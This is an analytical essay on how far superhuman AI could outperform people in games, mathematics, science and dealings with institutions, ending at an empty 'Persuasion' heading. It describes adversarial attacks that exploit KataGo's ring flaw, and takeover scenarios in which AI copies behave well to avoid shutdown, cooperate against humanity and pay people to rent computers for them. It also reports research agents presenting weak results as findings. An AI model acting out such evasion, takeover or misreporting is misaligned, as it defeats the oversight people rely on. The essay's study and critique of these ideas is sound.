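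AI Impacts concludes in *The range of human intelligence* that the range of human ability is wide compared with the range below it. It also cites differences between people in fields other than games. In one mathematics competition for university students, for example, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

This is good evidence against the idea that machines always pass quickly through the human range, but weaker evidence about the range of human intelligence. Most of the cases are board games, and much of the gap between a beginner and Carlsen comes from practice, while Yudkowsky's diagram is about ability. The number of years also depends on how many researchers worked on a problem and how fast their computers improved. AI Impacts itself warns against inferring much from the variation between people. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but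 that doesn't show how hard it would be to build a better one. In the same way, harmful mutations could make some people less able than others whether improving on the best human brain is very hard or very easy.

Averages over decades also hide how fast the final stage of progress can be. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that Go programs took about twenty years to go from losing to children with large handicaps to beating Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players, 4–1 in March 2016. Six months before that victory, they had never beaten a professional in an even game. Someone who follows only the top level of a field might see no progress by machines for decades and then see them quickly surpass the best people.

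There is no sign in the chess ratings that progress slowed after programs passed the world champion. From 1957 to 2006 the best program gained about 2,100 points, or 43 a year. From 2006 to 2020 it gained another 656, or 47 a year. The early ratings are unreliable, however.

### What people have learned from the machines

The most famous move by a machine is the 37th in AlphaGo's second game against Lee, which surprised both Lee and the commentators. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) notes that Go players still discuss it as an example of machine knowledge that people lacked. But one move can't show whether people could learn the idea behind it and use it in other positions.

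Schut and colleagues tried to find this out with AlphaZero. They looked for patterns in the numbers inside its neural network that went with particular plans. They kept only patterns containing something found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and then only those they could teach to another AI system. They turned each remaining pattern into a set of chess puzzles.

Four grandmasters each tried some puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each grandmaster had only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, and the one who improved least solved only one more puzzle than before. Together, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 52 afterward.

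One of the puzzles shows the kind of idea they were learning. AlphaZero moves a bishop to attack a knight, even though a pawn will then chase the bishop away. The bishop retreats to the square a human player would have chosen at the start, but the pawn's advance has left a weakness near the opponent's king. In one line of play, this lets AlphaZero give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. The grandmaster who saw the puzzle had put the bishop on its final square at once, and afterwards called AlphaZero's move "clever".

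Not every lesson worked. The study counted a move as right if it agreed with AlphaZero's. One grandmaster found the right move before a lesson on slowly gaining space while behind in material, but chose a wrong one after it. The study also had no comparison group of players who practised on ordinary puzzles, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier.

The results fit Deutsch's view that people can understand anything that can be understood, but they are a weak test of it. Schut and colleagues chose only ideas that another AI system could learn from examples, which excluded many of the ideas that would have been hardest to teach. The grandmasters also learned from the finished solutions. Learning some of AlphaZero's ideas has not enabled any of them to play like it.

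*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that AlphaZero's network contains many human chess concepts, although it was trained without human games. This is one reason to doubt that a much more capable system's thinking would have nothing in common with ours. But the fixed rules of chess reward certain ideas, such as keeping the king safe, which any strong player may have to discover.

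People have also learned from game programs without any special teaching method. The essayist Henrik Karlsson describes a burst of creativity in human Go that coincided with the release of Leela Zero, a free Go program. He thinks the timing matters because players could use a free program to build tools that showed the machine's reasoning, whereas before they could only copy its moves. Carlsen has called AlphaZero his "hero". AI Impacts suspects that today's best human ratings are higher than they would have been without chess programs, which would mean that the programs have raised the human standard they are measured against.

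### The Go program that loses to a trick

In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

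The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. Letting it search for longer helped only a little. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of its games.

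The attacker is a terrible Go player, and amateurs beat it easily. This breaks an assumption behind ratings like Elo, which place all players on a single scale. A 97% score against KataGo would put the attacker about 600 points above KataGo and far above every human, including the amateurs who beat it.

People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without computer help. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat almost anyone. He overcame this handicap by knowing one flaw in a stronger opponent, whereas Leela relied on greater skill when it played with fewer pieces.

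KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the original attacker stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it was soon winning 47% of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman setting. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs that were more thorough.

The first was a much longer course of the same training. A new attacker still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker used a new trick that didn't involve rings, and beat a slightly older version 91% of the time when KataGo examined fewer positions.

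For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the defender learned to deal with them. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of its games at a moderate setting. The third repair used a different type of neural network from KataGo's, and the ring trick still worked. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from learning by self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits certain mistakes.

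The repairs helped somewhat, since attackers generally needed more computing power or won less often against the repaired versions. No human champion has faced an opponent who practised on a frozen copy of their brain, and a person in that position would probably have weaknesses too. But a beginner who is told about the ring trick can learn to recognise and avoid it, even when the ring is a slightly different shape. KataGo saw many examples and still failed to learn the general idea. This is strong evidence that a system can be far better than people on average and still make a mistake that no competent person would make.

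### Mathematics

Mathematics is like games in that a proof is either valid or not, but it is much more open-ended. In 2026, AI systems began to produce results on problems that people had not been able to solve. Genewein and colleagues list several, including a proof that OpenAI used AI to construct about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The claimed result is that when an outside force acts on the fluid, the solution can "blow up", or break down after a finite time. Other systems produced possible refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic puzzles are for computers. The list also includes a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the kinds of problem on which quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones.

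On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They come from the same unreleased model as the Navier–Stokes proof.

Many of the 722 manuscripts, and the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anyone can rerun that check without trusting OpenAI, but it only establishes that the conclusion follows from the definitions in the file. A person still has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the theorem in the paper, which can be difficult when the definitions are complicated.

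The remaining manuscripts need human readers. OpenAI says the results without a Lean version could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). Referees often take months over one difficult paper, so judging hundreds will take a long time. Genewein and colleagues call the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis "candidate" refutations, which is the right word until specialists have accepted them. Mathematicians outside OpenAI must also accept the Navier–Stokes proof before it can count as settled.

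If most of these results hold up, they will be better evidence about superhuman ability than a chess rating, because a solution to an old open problem is something no person had managed. They would still be hard to turn into a measure of headroom, because the number of successes means little without the number of attempts, and some problems are open mainly because few people have tried them.

### Clear rules and quick feedback

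Game programs learned under unusually good conditions. The rules are complete, every game has a definite result, and a practice game takes little time and computing. AlphaGo Zero could play its five million games because none of them had consequences. A company can't launch five million products to see which ones sell, and a single laboratory experiment may take months. Mathematics is somewhere in between, because a computer can quickly check a formal proof but can't check whether the theorem was worth proving.

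Poor feedback in a field probably leaves more room for a machine to surpass people, because people learn from feedback too. Go players had studied their game for many centuries, with a clear result at the end of every game, and they were still well short of the best play. People who run hospitals or write laws get much less reliable information about their mistakes, so they are probably even further from the best possible performance. But a machine would also need reliable information to improve, so it may have no quick way to surpass people in these fields, even if much better performance is possible.

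Success in one field is also weak evidence of breadth. Bostrom, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, observed that bats interpret sonar better than people do. That doesn't suggest bats could match people at other tasks. Similarly, KataGo can only play Go. The results in mathematics are somewhat more informative about breadth, because one of the candidate refutations came from Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose system that also writes software and answers questions about history.

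People can miss a system's weaknesses even when they get good feedback. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts had used it to study Go. But as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring trick before they trained a program to look for flaws. In Go, the mistake leads to a lost game within minutes, but a similar flaw in a system that advises on economic policy might not show up for years, and even then people might blame something else.

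## What could it do in science and engineering, and what would slow it down?

Scientists rarely get feedback as quick and clear as a game-playing program does. Several writers still expect a vastly superhuman AI system to make decades' worth of discoveries within a few years. Whether it could do this depends on how much of research is thinking, which a machine might do much faster, and how much is waiting for cells to grow, factories to open or patients to recover.

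### A century of progress in ten years

The best-known forecast is Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude, so he has a commercial interest in optimism about AI. He imagines a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at ten to a hundred times human speed and runs as millions of copies. One copy would fall well short of the DeepMind definition of superintelligence, but millions working together might meet it. Amodei predicts they would achieve in five to ten years what human biologists would have achieved in the next 50 to 100.

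His list of likely results includes preventing or treating nearly every natural infectious disease, curing most mental illness, cutting cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, and doubling the human lifespan to 150 years. Some of these extend existing trends. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and a century at that rate would cut them by 87%, only somewhat less than his figure.

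Amodei's argument about lifespan is weaker. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century largely because fewer children died, and preventing those deaths doesn't slow ageing, as he acknowledges. He also mentions drugs that increase the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%, though many treatments that work in rats fail in people.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring about a century of technological progress across all fields within a decade. At that pace, the twelve years between the first satellite and the first Moon landing would shrink to about 14 months.

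Genewein and colleagues begin their argument with the number of researchers. They cite a rough estimate that the "population" of AI systems could grow 25-fold a year. At that rate, one AI researcher would become nearly 400,000 in four years.

Adding researchers doesn't produce proportionally more progress, because discoveries get harder to make as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Finding and training those people took decades. With AI researchers, a company could make the same increase within hours by reassigning computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. However, Genewein and colleagues point out that the increase applies only to the thinking. AI researchers that need the same microscope would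 still have to take turns using it.

### Building with single molecules

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines about the size of large molecules that would build objects by bringing reactive molecules together at exactly chosen points. These "assemblers" could also build more assemblers, so a few could multiply into a factory. Drexler expected AI systems to do much of the design work.

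Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, thought such machines were impossible. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he described two problems, which he called "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". A chemical reaction depends on many neighbouring atoms as well as the two that join, so an assembler would need a finger for each of them. But fingers are made of atoms too, and there isn't enough room for them all. Some atoms would also stick to the fingers and not come off.

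Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers. It would hold a reactive molecule by one end and guide the other end into place. He pointed out that the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, already builds precise products without holding each atom. Smalley answered in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003 that ribosomes and enzymes need water, and so can't make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Without something like an enzyme, he said, pushing two molecules together won't usually cause the reaction you want. Drexler said chemists knew many reactions that need neither water nor enzymes, and his machines would use those.

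Each of them had a good point. The ribosome shows that molecular machines can build things precisely, but only out of the soft materials that living things use. Some evidence suggests that mechanical force can also do chemistry on harder materials. In 2003 a team in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back. That is still very far from manufacturing, and nobody has yet built a general-purpose assembler. In 2006 the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast or how accurate such manufacturing would be. Genewein and colleagues likewise say it is not certain that a superintelligence could reshape matter at will with tiny robots.

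No amount of intelligence can make impossible reactions happen. But if the necessary reactions are possible, finding a way to build the first assembler is largely a design problem, where a superintelligence might have a large advantage. A designer can also avoid parts whose behaviour is hard to calculate, whereas a biologist has to work with existing cells.

### The returns to intelligence

Economists often ask how much one more worker or machine would add to a firm's output. Amodei suggests asking, similarly, how much being smarter would help with a particular task, and how soon. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory might gain little from more intelligence if it lacks something else it needs. Amodei lists five things that could limit progress.

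One thing that would slow it down is the time that processes in the outside world take. Bacteria may need days or weeks to grow, experiments on animals take months, and studies of long-term effects in people can take decades. Scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, so these times add up.

A lack of data is a separate limit. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and cleverer physicists might only produce more theories. In biology, the problem is more often the quality of the data than the quantity. For example, a measurement of the proteins in a tissue sample may not show which cells they came from.

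Some problems also have what Amodei calls intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, small errors grow so fast that even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than today's computers. Not all of the human body's chemistry is chaotic, but its reactions affect one another so much that a drug aimed at one usually changes others.

Constraints from people include laws, habits and government decisions. Nuclear power and supersonic passenger flight both worked, but neither spread as far as engineers had hoped. In medicine the main constraint is the clinical trial. Amodei thinks trials take so long mostly because most drugs barely work. This is consistent with the statistics of trials, since the number of patients needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the drug's effect. A drug that helps a fifth as much as another needs a trial with about 25 times as many patients.

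A superintelligence that designed much better drugs could test them in much smaller trials. Amodei notes that the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, which worked very well, won approval in nine months. But small trials often miss rare harms. A trial of 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of including even one case of a side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000. If a harm takes ten years to appear, no trial can find it sooner unless someone discovers an earlier sign of it.

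The last of the five is physical law, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Most research is so far from these limits that one of the other four would stop progress first.

Amodei expects the limits other than physical law to loosen over time. An AI system might develop cell cultures that replace some animal experiments, or help people build a larger particle accelerator sooner. He thinks these limits would hold up an AI system much of the time at first, but that it would gradually find ways around them.

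He also has a reason for expecting high returns to intelligence in biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or change living things. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

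The CRISPR example is less clear than it looks, because during those 25 years scientists also had to do experiments to learn what CRISPR does in bacteria and how it cuts DNA. A cleverer biologist might have done these experiments sooner, but would still have had to do some of them.

Amodei estimates a tenfold speed-up. He is "very skeptical" that AI could fit a hundred years of progress into one year, but open to the idea that it could fit a thousand years into five to ten. Both would require at least a hundredfold speed-up, but he finds the second more plausible because he expects an unavoidable delay at the start while people build equipment and repeat experiments. A delay of a year or two would rule out a century of progress in one year. It would matter much less over ten years, because thousands of projects could run side by side once the equipment was ready.

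### How much faster would a project go?

Suppose a research project takes ten years, with seven spent on thinking and three on experiments that nobody can speed up. An AI system that does the thinking 1,000 times faster would finish it in about two and a half days. The experiments would still take three years, so the whole project would go only about 3.3 times faster.

Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law:

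speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. With p = 0.7 and s = 1,000, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.3 + 0.0007), or about 3.3. Thinking ten times faster would give a speed-up of 2.7, and thinking infinitely fast would give 3.33. Almost all further improvement must therefore come from the experiments.

A smarter system might also shorten that time. Say the three years consist of twelve three-month experiments, each starting when the previous one ends. The table shows the effect of three changes, made one after another.

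| Change | Time spent on experiments | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Faster thinking only | 3 years | 3.3 times |
| Better choices, so that six experiments are enough | 18 months | 6.6 times |
| Experiments run two at a time | 9 months | 13 times |
| Simulation replaces one of the three remaining rounds | 6 months | 20 times |

Together, these changes raise the speed-up from about threefold to about twentyfold, although the cells grow no faster. But even if one experiment were enough, the project would still take three months, a 39-fold speed-up. A hundredfold speed-up would mean finishing in about five weeks, which would require finding a quicker kind of experiment.

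Two of the changes also work against each other. A team that runs two experiments at once can't use the result of the first to choose the second, so it will probably run some that turn out to be unnecessary. It also needs twice the equipment.

The 70% is only an illustration. Nobody has a reliable figure for science as a whole, and the share surely differs between fields such as pure mathematics and the study of ageing. Scientists also do much of their thinking while they wait for results, so a machine that took over that part of the thinking would save less time than the formula suggests.

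### Is thinking enough?

The writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his blog The Technium, he says that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it. He also says that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

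Kelly doesn't think simulation solves the problem. He argues that a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body itself. A simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out. Researchers then have to check whether the missing parts matter, which takes as long as the real process.

However, a simulation can be useful without including everything. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without following each atom as the protein folds, and it has saved biologists a great deal of laboratory work. But it learned from well over 100,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over several decades, which supports Kelly's point that the data must come from somewhere.

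Kelly accepts that AI will make discovery significantly faster, but he rejects the idea that discoveries will pour out in the minute, day or year after a superhuman system appears. Amodei rejects that idea too, and says that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", so the two disagree less than their tone suggests. Kelly doesn't estimate how much faster science could go, and most of his argument is compatible with a tenfold speed-up.

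*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly, also accepts that slow physical work could be the main obstacle for a new superintelligence, but adds that a system could still become very powerful over years instead of weeks. Kelly had also argued that every mind must trade one ability for another. The essay replies that an AI system could give up abilities people need for living in groups and use those resources for science.

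The systems theorist Francis Heylighen makes a newer version of the objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). He says that more computing helps greatly with well-structured problems such as chess, programming and proofs, but that most real decisions involve societies, markets or ecosystems, where reliable information soon runs out and further reasoning adds little. He also thinks the recent leap in AI came from absorbing what people had learned and written down over thousands of years, and that this supply is nearly exhausted. He says that learning more requires interacting with the world, which no AI system could do on its own.

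This is a strong objection to an AI system that only reads, but Amodei describes a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and carries them out by controlling laboratory robots or instructing people. Heylighen says that science needs sensors, robots, microscopes and telescopes, but an AI system could use all of these. He still has a point about independence, because the system would depend on people for as long as they build the instruments and run many of the laboratories.

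Heylighen also accepts that AI could find patterns that people have missed in existing data. This may lead to many discoveries, because scientists have collected far more data than they have had time to examine.

### Could it invent new concepts?

Some scientific advances require an idea that nobody has had before. Before Isaac Newton, for instance, no one had a concept of gravity that covered both falling objects and the orbits of planets. Genewein and colleagues describe a possible obstacle they call the abstraction barrier. Today's systems learn mainly from human writing, so they may be able to recombine human concepts but not create new ones. If so, they might surpass people only in speed and memory.

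The hypothesis comes from Alexander Lerchner, one of the paper's co-authors. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that computation alone can't discover a basic new concept, because that takes a being whose experiences can connect symbols to the physical world. The paper gives the example of a modern AI system trained on as much text as today's systems, but with only the science from before Newton. Such a system seems very unlikely to reason its way to quantum mechanics, since it would lack calculus and any idea of electromagnetism.

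Newton couldn't have done that either. Many people needed more than two centuries of experiments and mathematics to get from his work to quantum mechanics. In a fairer comparison, thousands of copies of the system would have laboratories and a long time to work.

AlphaZero discovered chess ideas that grandmasters had not known, which is evidence against the strongest version of the barrier. But it learned by playing rather than from human writing. This suggests that a system might overcome the barrier by learning from its own actions, which is one of the remedies Genewein and colleagues propose. They add that even if no single system could think beyond human concepts, a very large number of fast copies might achieve far more than people can.

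A system that did invent new concepts would face what the paper calls the embodied bottleneck. It could propose new physical laws very quickly, but it would have to test them in physical experiments, which are limited by the speed of chemical reactions and heavy equipment. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015. A superintelligence would surely have detected them sooner, but it would still have needed to build the detector. Genewein and colleagues think this bottleneck could limit the growth of machine intelligence to the pace of experimental science.

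The size of the speed-up depends on the field. AI experiments take computers and time, but they don't require waiting for animals to grow old. The same calculation that gives a small speed-up for drug trials could give a large one for software. The paper treats the abstraction barrier and the embodied bottleneck as open questions.

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test that bears on the first of them. Developers would train an AI system only on what people knew up to about 1900 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which he completed in 1915. The system would start with calculus, the theory of electromagnetism and some puzzling measurements of the speed of light, so the test is much fairer than asking a system to derive quantum mechanics from pre-Newtonian science. A success would also be hard to explain as a recombination of familiar ideas, because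 general relativity treats gravity as a curving of space and time.

The test would be difficult to run. There is much less text from before 1900 than on today's internet, so a system might fail because it had too little to learn from. A few later sentences left in the training data could also give the answer away. Passing would show that a system could invent a theory in physics, where people have sometimes made great progress through thought and a few measurements, but that approach may work much less well in biology.

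### What AI systems have done so far

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that scientists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents, copies of the system that can plan and carry out tasks by themselves, worked for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 enzymes, which they narrowed to the 20 most promising. One agent then noticed that the DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme had a repeating pattern similar to the one found in CRISPR.

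Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months. If all the agents worked for the full 21 hours, they spent about 20,000 hours on it in total, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. The speed came largely from running many copies at once.

The biological importance of the finding is unknown. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that scientists had already identified the enzyme, and that Anthropic claims only to have recognised the pattern beside it and what that pattern might mean. Nobody has shown what the system does or whether it can edit genes. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of gene editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing", but Scripps News also quotes the geneticist Aaron Engelhart, who says the results are preliminary. No peer-reviewed journal has published the work.

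Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings but had shared key parts with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre worries that Anthropic used this information to train later models. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't read them. NDTV reports there is no established evidence that Mestre's work played a part.

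Who found the system first matters a great deal to Mestre, but much less for judging what AI can do. If Claude found the pattern without his data, it repeated in a day something specialists considered worth years of study. If his data did reach Claude, the search shows little about its ability to make discoveries. Either way, the agents shortened only the first stage. Learning what the molecules do still requires experiments, which can go only as fast as the lab work allows.

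AI systems have succeeded more clearly in software, where tests are quick and cheap. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI translating Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The goal of such a task is easy to state, since the new version should do what the old one did, but research often has no goal that can be stated so easily.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could handle that kind of work. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model usage, plus computing power for experiments, to answer each question. Those researchers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

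They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made poor research decisions. They started with ideas close to the original authors' ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither spent even half of its budget for using the model.

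The agents also sent their drafts to other AI systems for criticism, which never recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human reviewers found later. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text, although they needed to change the research.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Two of the study's authors, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, advocate the "normal technology" view, so the result matches what they expected. However, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent made nearly all the same mistakes. Heylighen takes the study as a sign that agents do much worse than people at open-ended research. The study didn't include people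 working under the same six-day limit, though, and the original authors had spent months on their questions.

These projects involved no cells, patients or factories, and the agents finished with time and money to spare. The quality of their thinking held them back. The calculation with 70% thinking assumes that a machine thinks at least as well as the scientists it replaces, which was not true in this study. A superintelligence would by definition do better, so the result shows how far 2026 systems were from that level rather than what a superintelligence could do. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

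## What could it do in dealings with people, institutions and computer networks?

Slow experiments would hold back even a superintelligence in biology. But a conversation takes only minutes, and breaking into a computer network may too, so a much smarter system might get results quickly in these areas. Some writers argue that it could take control from people altogether. Others think extra intelligence helps far less in politics and business than in chess. AI systems now compete with experts at persuasion and forecasting, so we have some evidence for testing these arguments.

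### The conquistadors

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in If Anyone Builds It that an AI might gain a decisive advantage even if it were strongly superior in only one or two respects. They say that groups of people have often used fairly small leads in science, technology and planning to dominate other groups. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered. They expect an AI's lead to be much larger. They also say that small advantages can compound. For example, an investor who earns 1% a week more than everyone else will be about 1.7 times as rich as the others after one year and 13 times as rich after five.

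Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, two years later with the help of smallpox and local allies. The Aztecs had at first driven the Spaniards out of the city and killed hundreds of them. Smallpox then reached the city in 1520 and killed a large share of its people, including the emperor. Most of the army that besieged the city came from Tlaxcala and other places that wanted to be rid of Aztec rule. Norse settlers, who had iron weapons but no epidemic or powerful allies to help them, had given up on North America about five centuries earlier.

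The smallpox weakens the comparison because it was luck. The allies weaken it less, because Cortés had to find out who hated the Aztecs and win them over, and a clever machine might be good at that too. However, he didn't create the hatred, and a machine might not find a society so divided.

The conquest also shows the power of ships, steel and horses more than the power of intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that greater intelligence would produce better equipment. That is probably true in the long run, but a new AI system would start with whatever equipment people let it use.

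### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thinks AI systems could defeat humanity without being any cleverer than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he imagines a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can. He assumes that copies of the system work together against humanity, and does not discuss why they would.

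Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that has just trained one can use the same computers to run many copies. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each. In Bostrom's terms, this would be a collective superintelligence made of ordinary minds.

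The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing the training takes. If training took a thousandth of what Karnofsky assumes, the same computers would run several hundred thousand copies. By his own comparison, that is still more than the number of people Google employs, but far too few to rival humanity.

Karnofsky argues that the AI copies might avoid having their servers switched off by behaving well until they had somewhere safe to run. They could perhaps get this by persuading or paying people to rent property and computers for them. To explain how they could be dangerous without bodies, he asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks we should be worried about such people.

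Another objection is that many companies and governments would have AI systems, so no single group of copies could dominate. Karnofsky answers that this doesn't help if the systems cooperate against people. But if systems with different owners don't cooperate, each group of millions of copies faces other groups of millions and loses most of its advantage. Copies also share weaknesses, so a trick that fools one would probably fool them all, as the ring trick fools every copy of KataGo.

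### Strategy in an unpredictable world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, including hacking. But they think people will have AI tools too, so the contest would be between an AI system with its own long-term plans and people using AI systems that have only short-term goals. They think most stories about machines taking over wrongly compare the machine with people who lack such tools.

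Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if someone can judge the result on its own merits, like a bridge design or a piece of software. A company's strategy for the next decade doesn't qualify, because nobody can be confident it is good until the company has tried it. They imagine two firms, one run by a person with AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They expect the second firm to have little advantage, if any.

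Their main reason is that small, unpredictable events matter more the further ahead one looks, until a sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. A plan that relies on a long chain of moves and countermoves is therefore fragile. If the planner has a 90% chance of predicting each of 20 steps correctly, the whole plan has only a 12% chance of going as expected.

However, a good strategist revises a 20-step plan along the way. A chess program chooses a new move after every reply, and an AI running a company could revise its strategy every hour. The argument works well against a very elaborate plot, but less well against a system that makes slightly better decisions thousands of times a year.

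Barak and Edelman also cite test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Men who became doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, compared with about 0.85 for heads of companies with at least 250 employees and about 0.6 for mayors. They argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top one in a thousand, about three standard deviations above average.

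This is fairly weak evidence about superintelligence. The heads of large companies scored higher than the heads of small ones, so intelligence may have helped somewhat. Boards and voters also choose leaders for reasons other than how well they would plan. Everyone in the sample was within the human range of intelligence, so the results can't show what a far more intelligent mind would achieve.

They also expect long-term strategy to be hard to learn. If each action in a task has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.6% of attempts will get through 100 actions and produce a useful result to learn from. Unlike a chess program, a company can't go back and try a different move.

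Barak and Edelman claim only that long-range plans are unlikely to give an AI system a large advantage. One reader of the essay objected that an AI system needs only one such plan that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none could, but their claim doesn't require that. They disagree with Karnofsky mostly about whether people's own AI systems would stay on people's side. They expect this because those systems have no long-term goals, while Karnofsky assumes that many would change sides. If he is right, people might lose even to systems that plan no better than people do.

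### Rules and headroom

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has little room to outperform experts in some fields, because skilled people are already close to the best possible performance and most of the remaining error comes from chance. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Like Barak and Edelman, they compare AI with people who can use AI, rather than with people working alone.

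*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a bank that requires two people to approve every large transfer will still require both approvals when its software becomes more capable.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI systems will start improving themselves within two to ten years, and that claims about what AI can't do will then no longer hold. That may be true of claims about how well machines reason, but even a brilliant system would still have to persuade the two people, break into the bank's computers or foresee a situation the rules don't cover.

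### Persuasion

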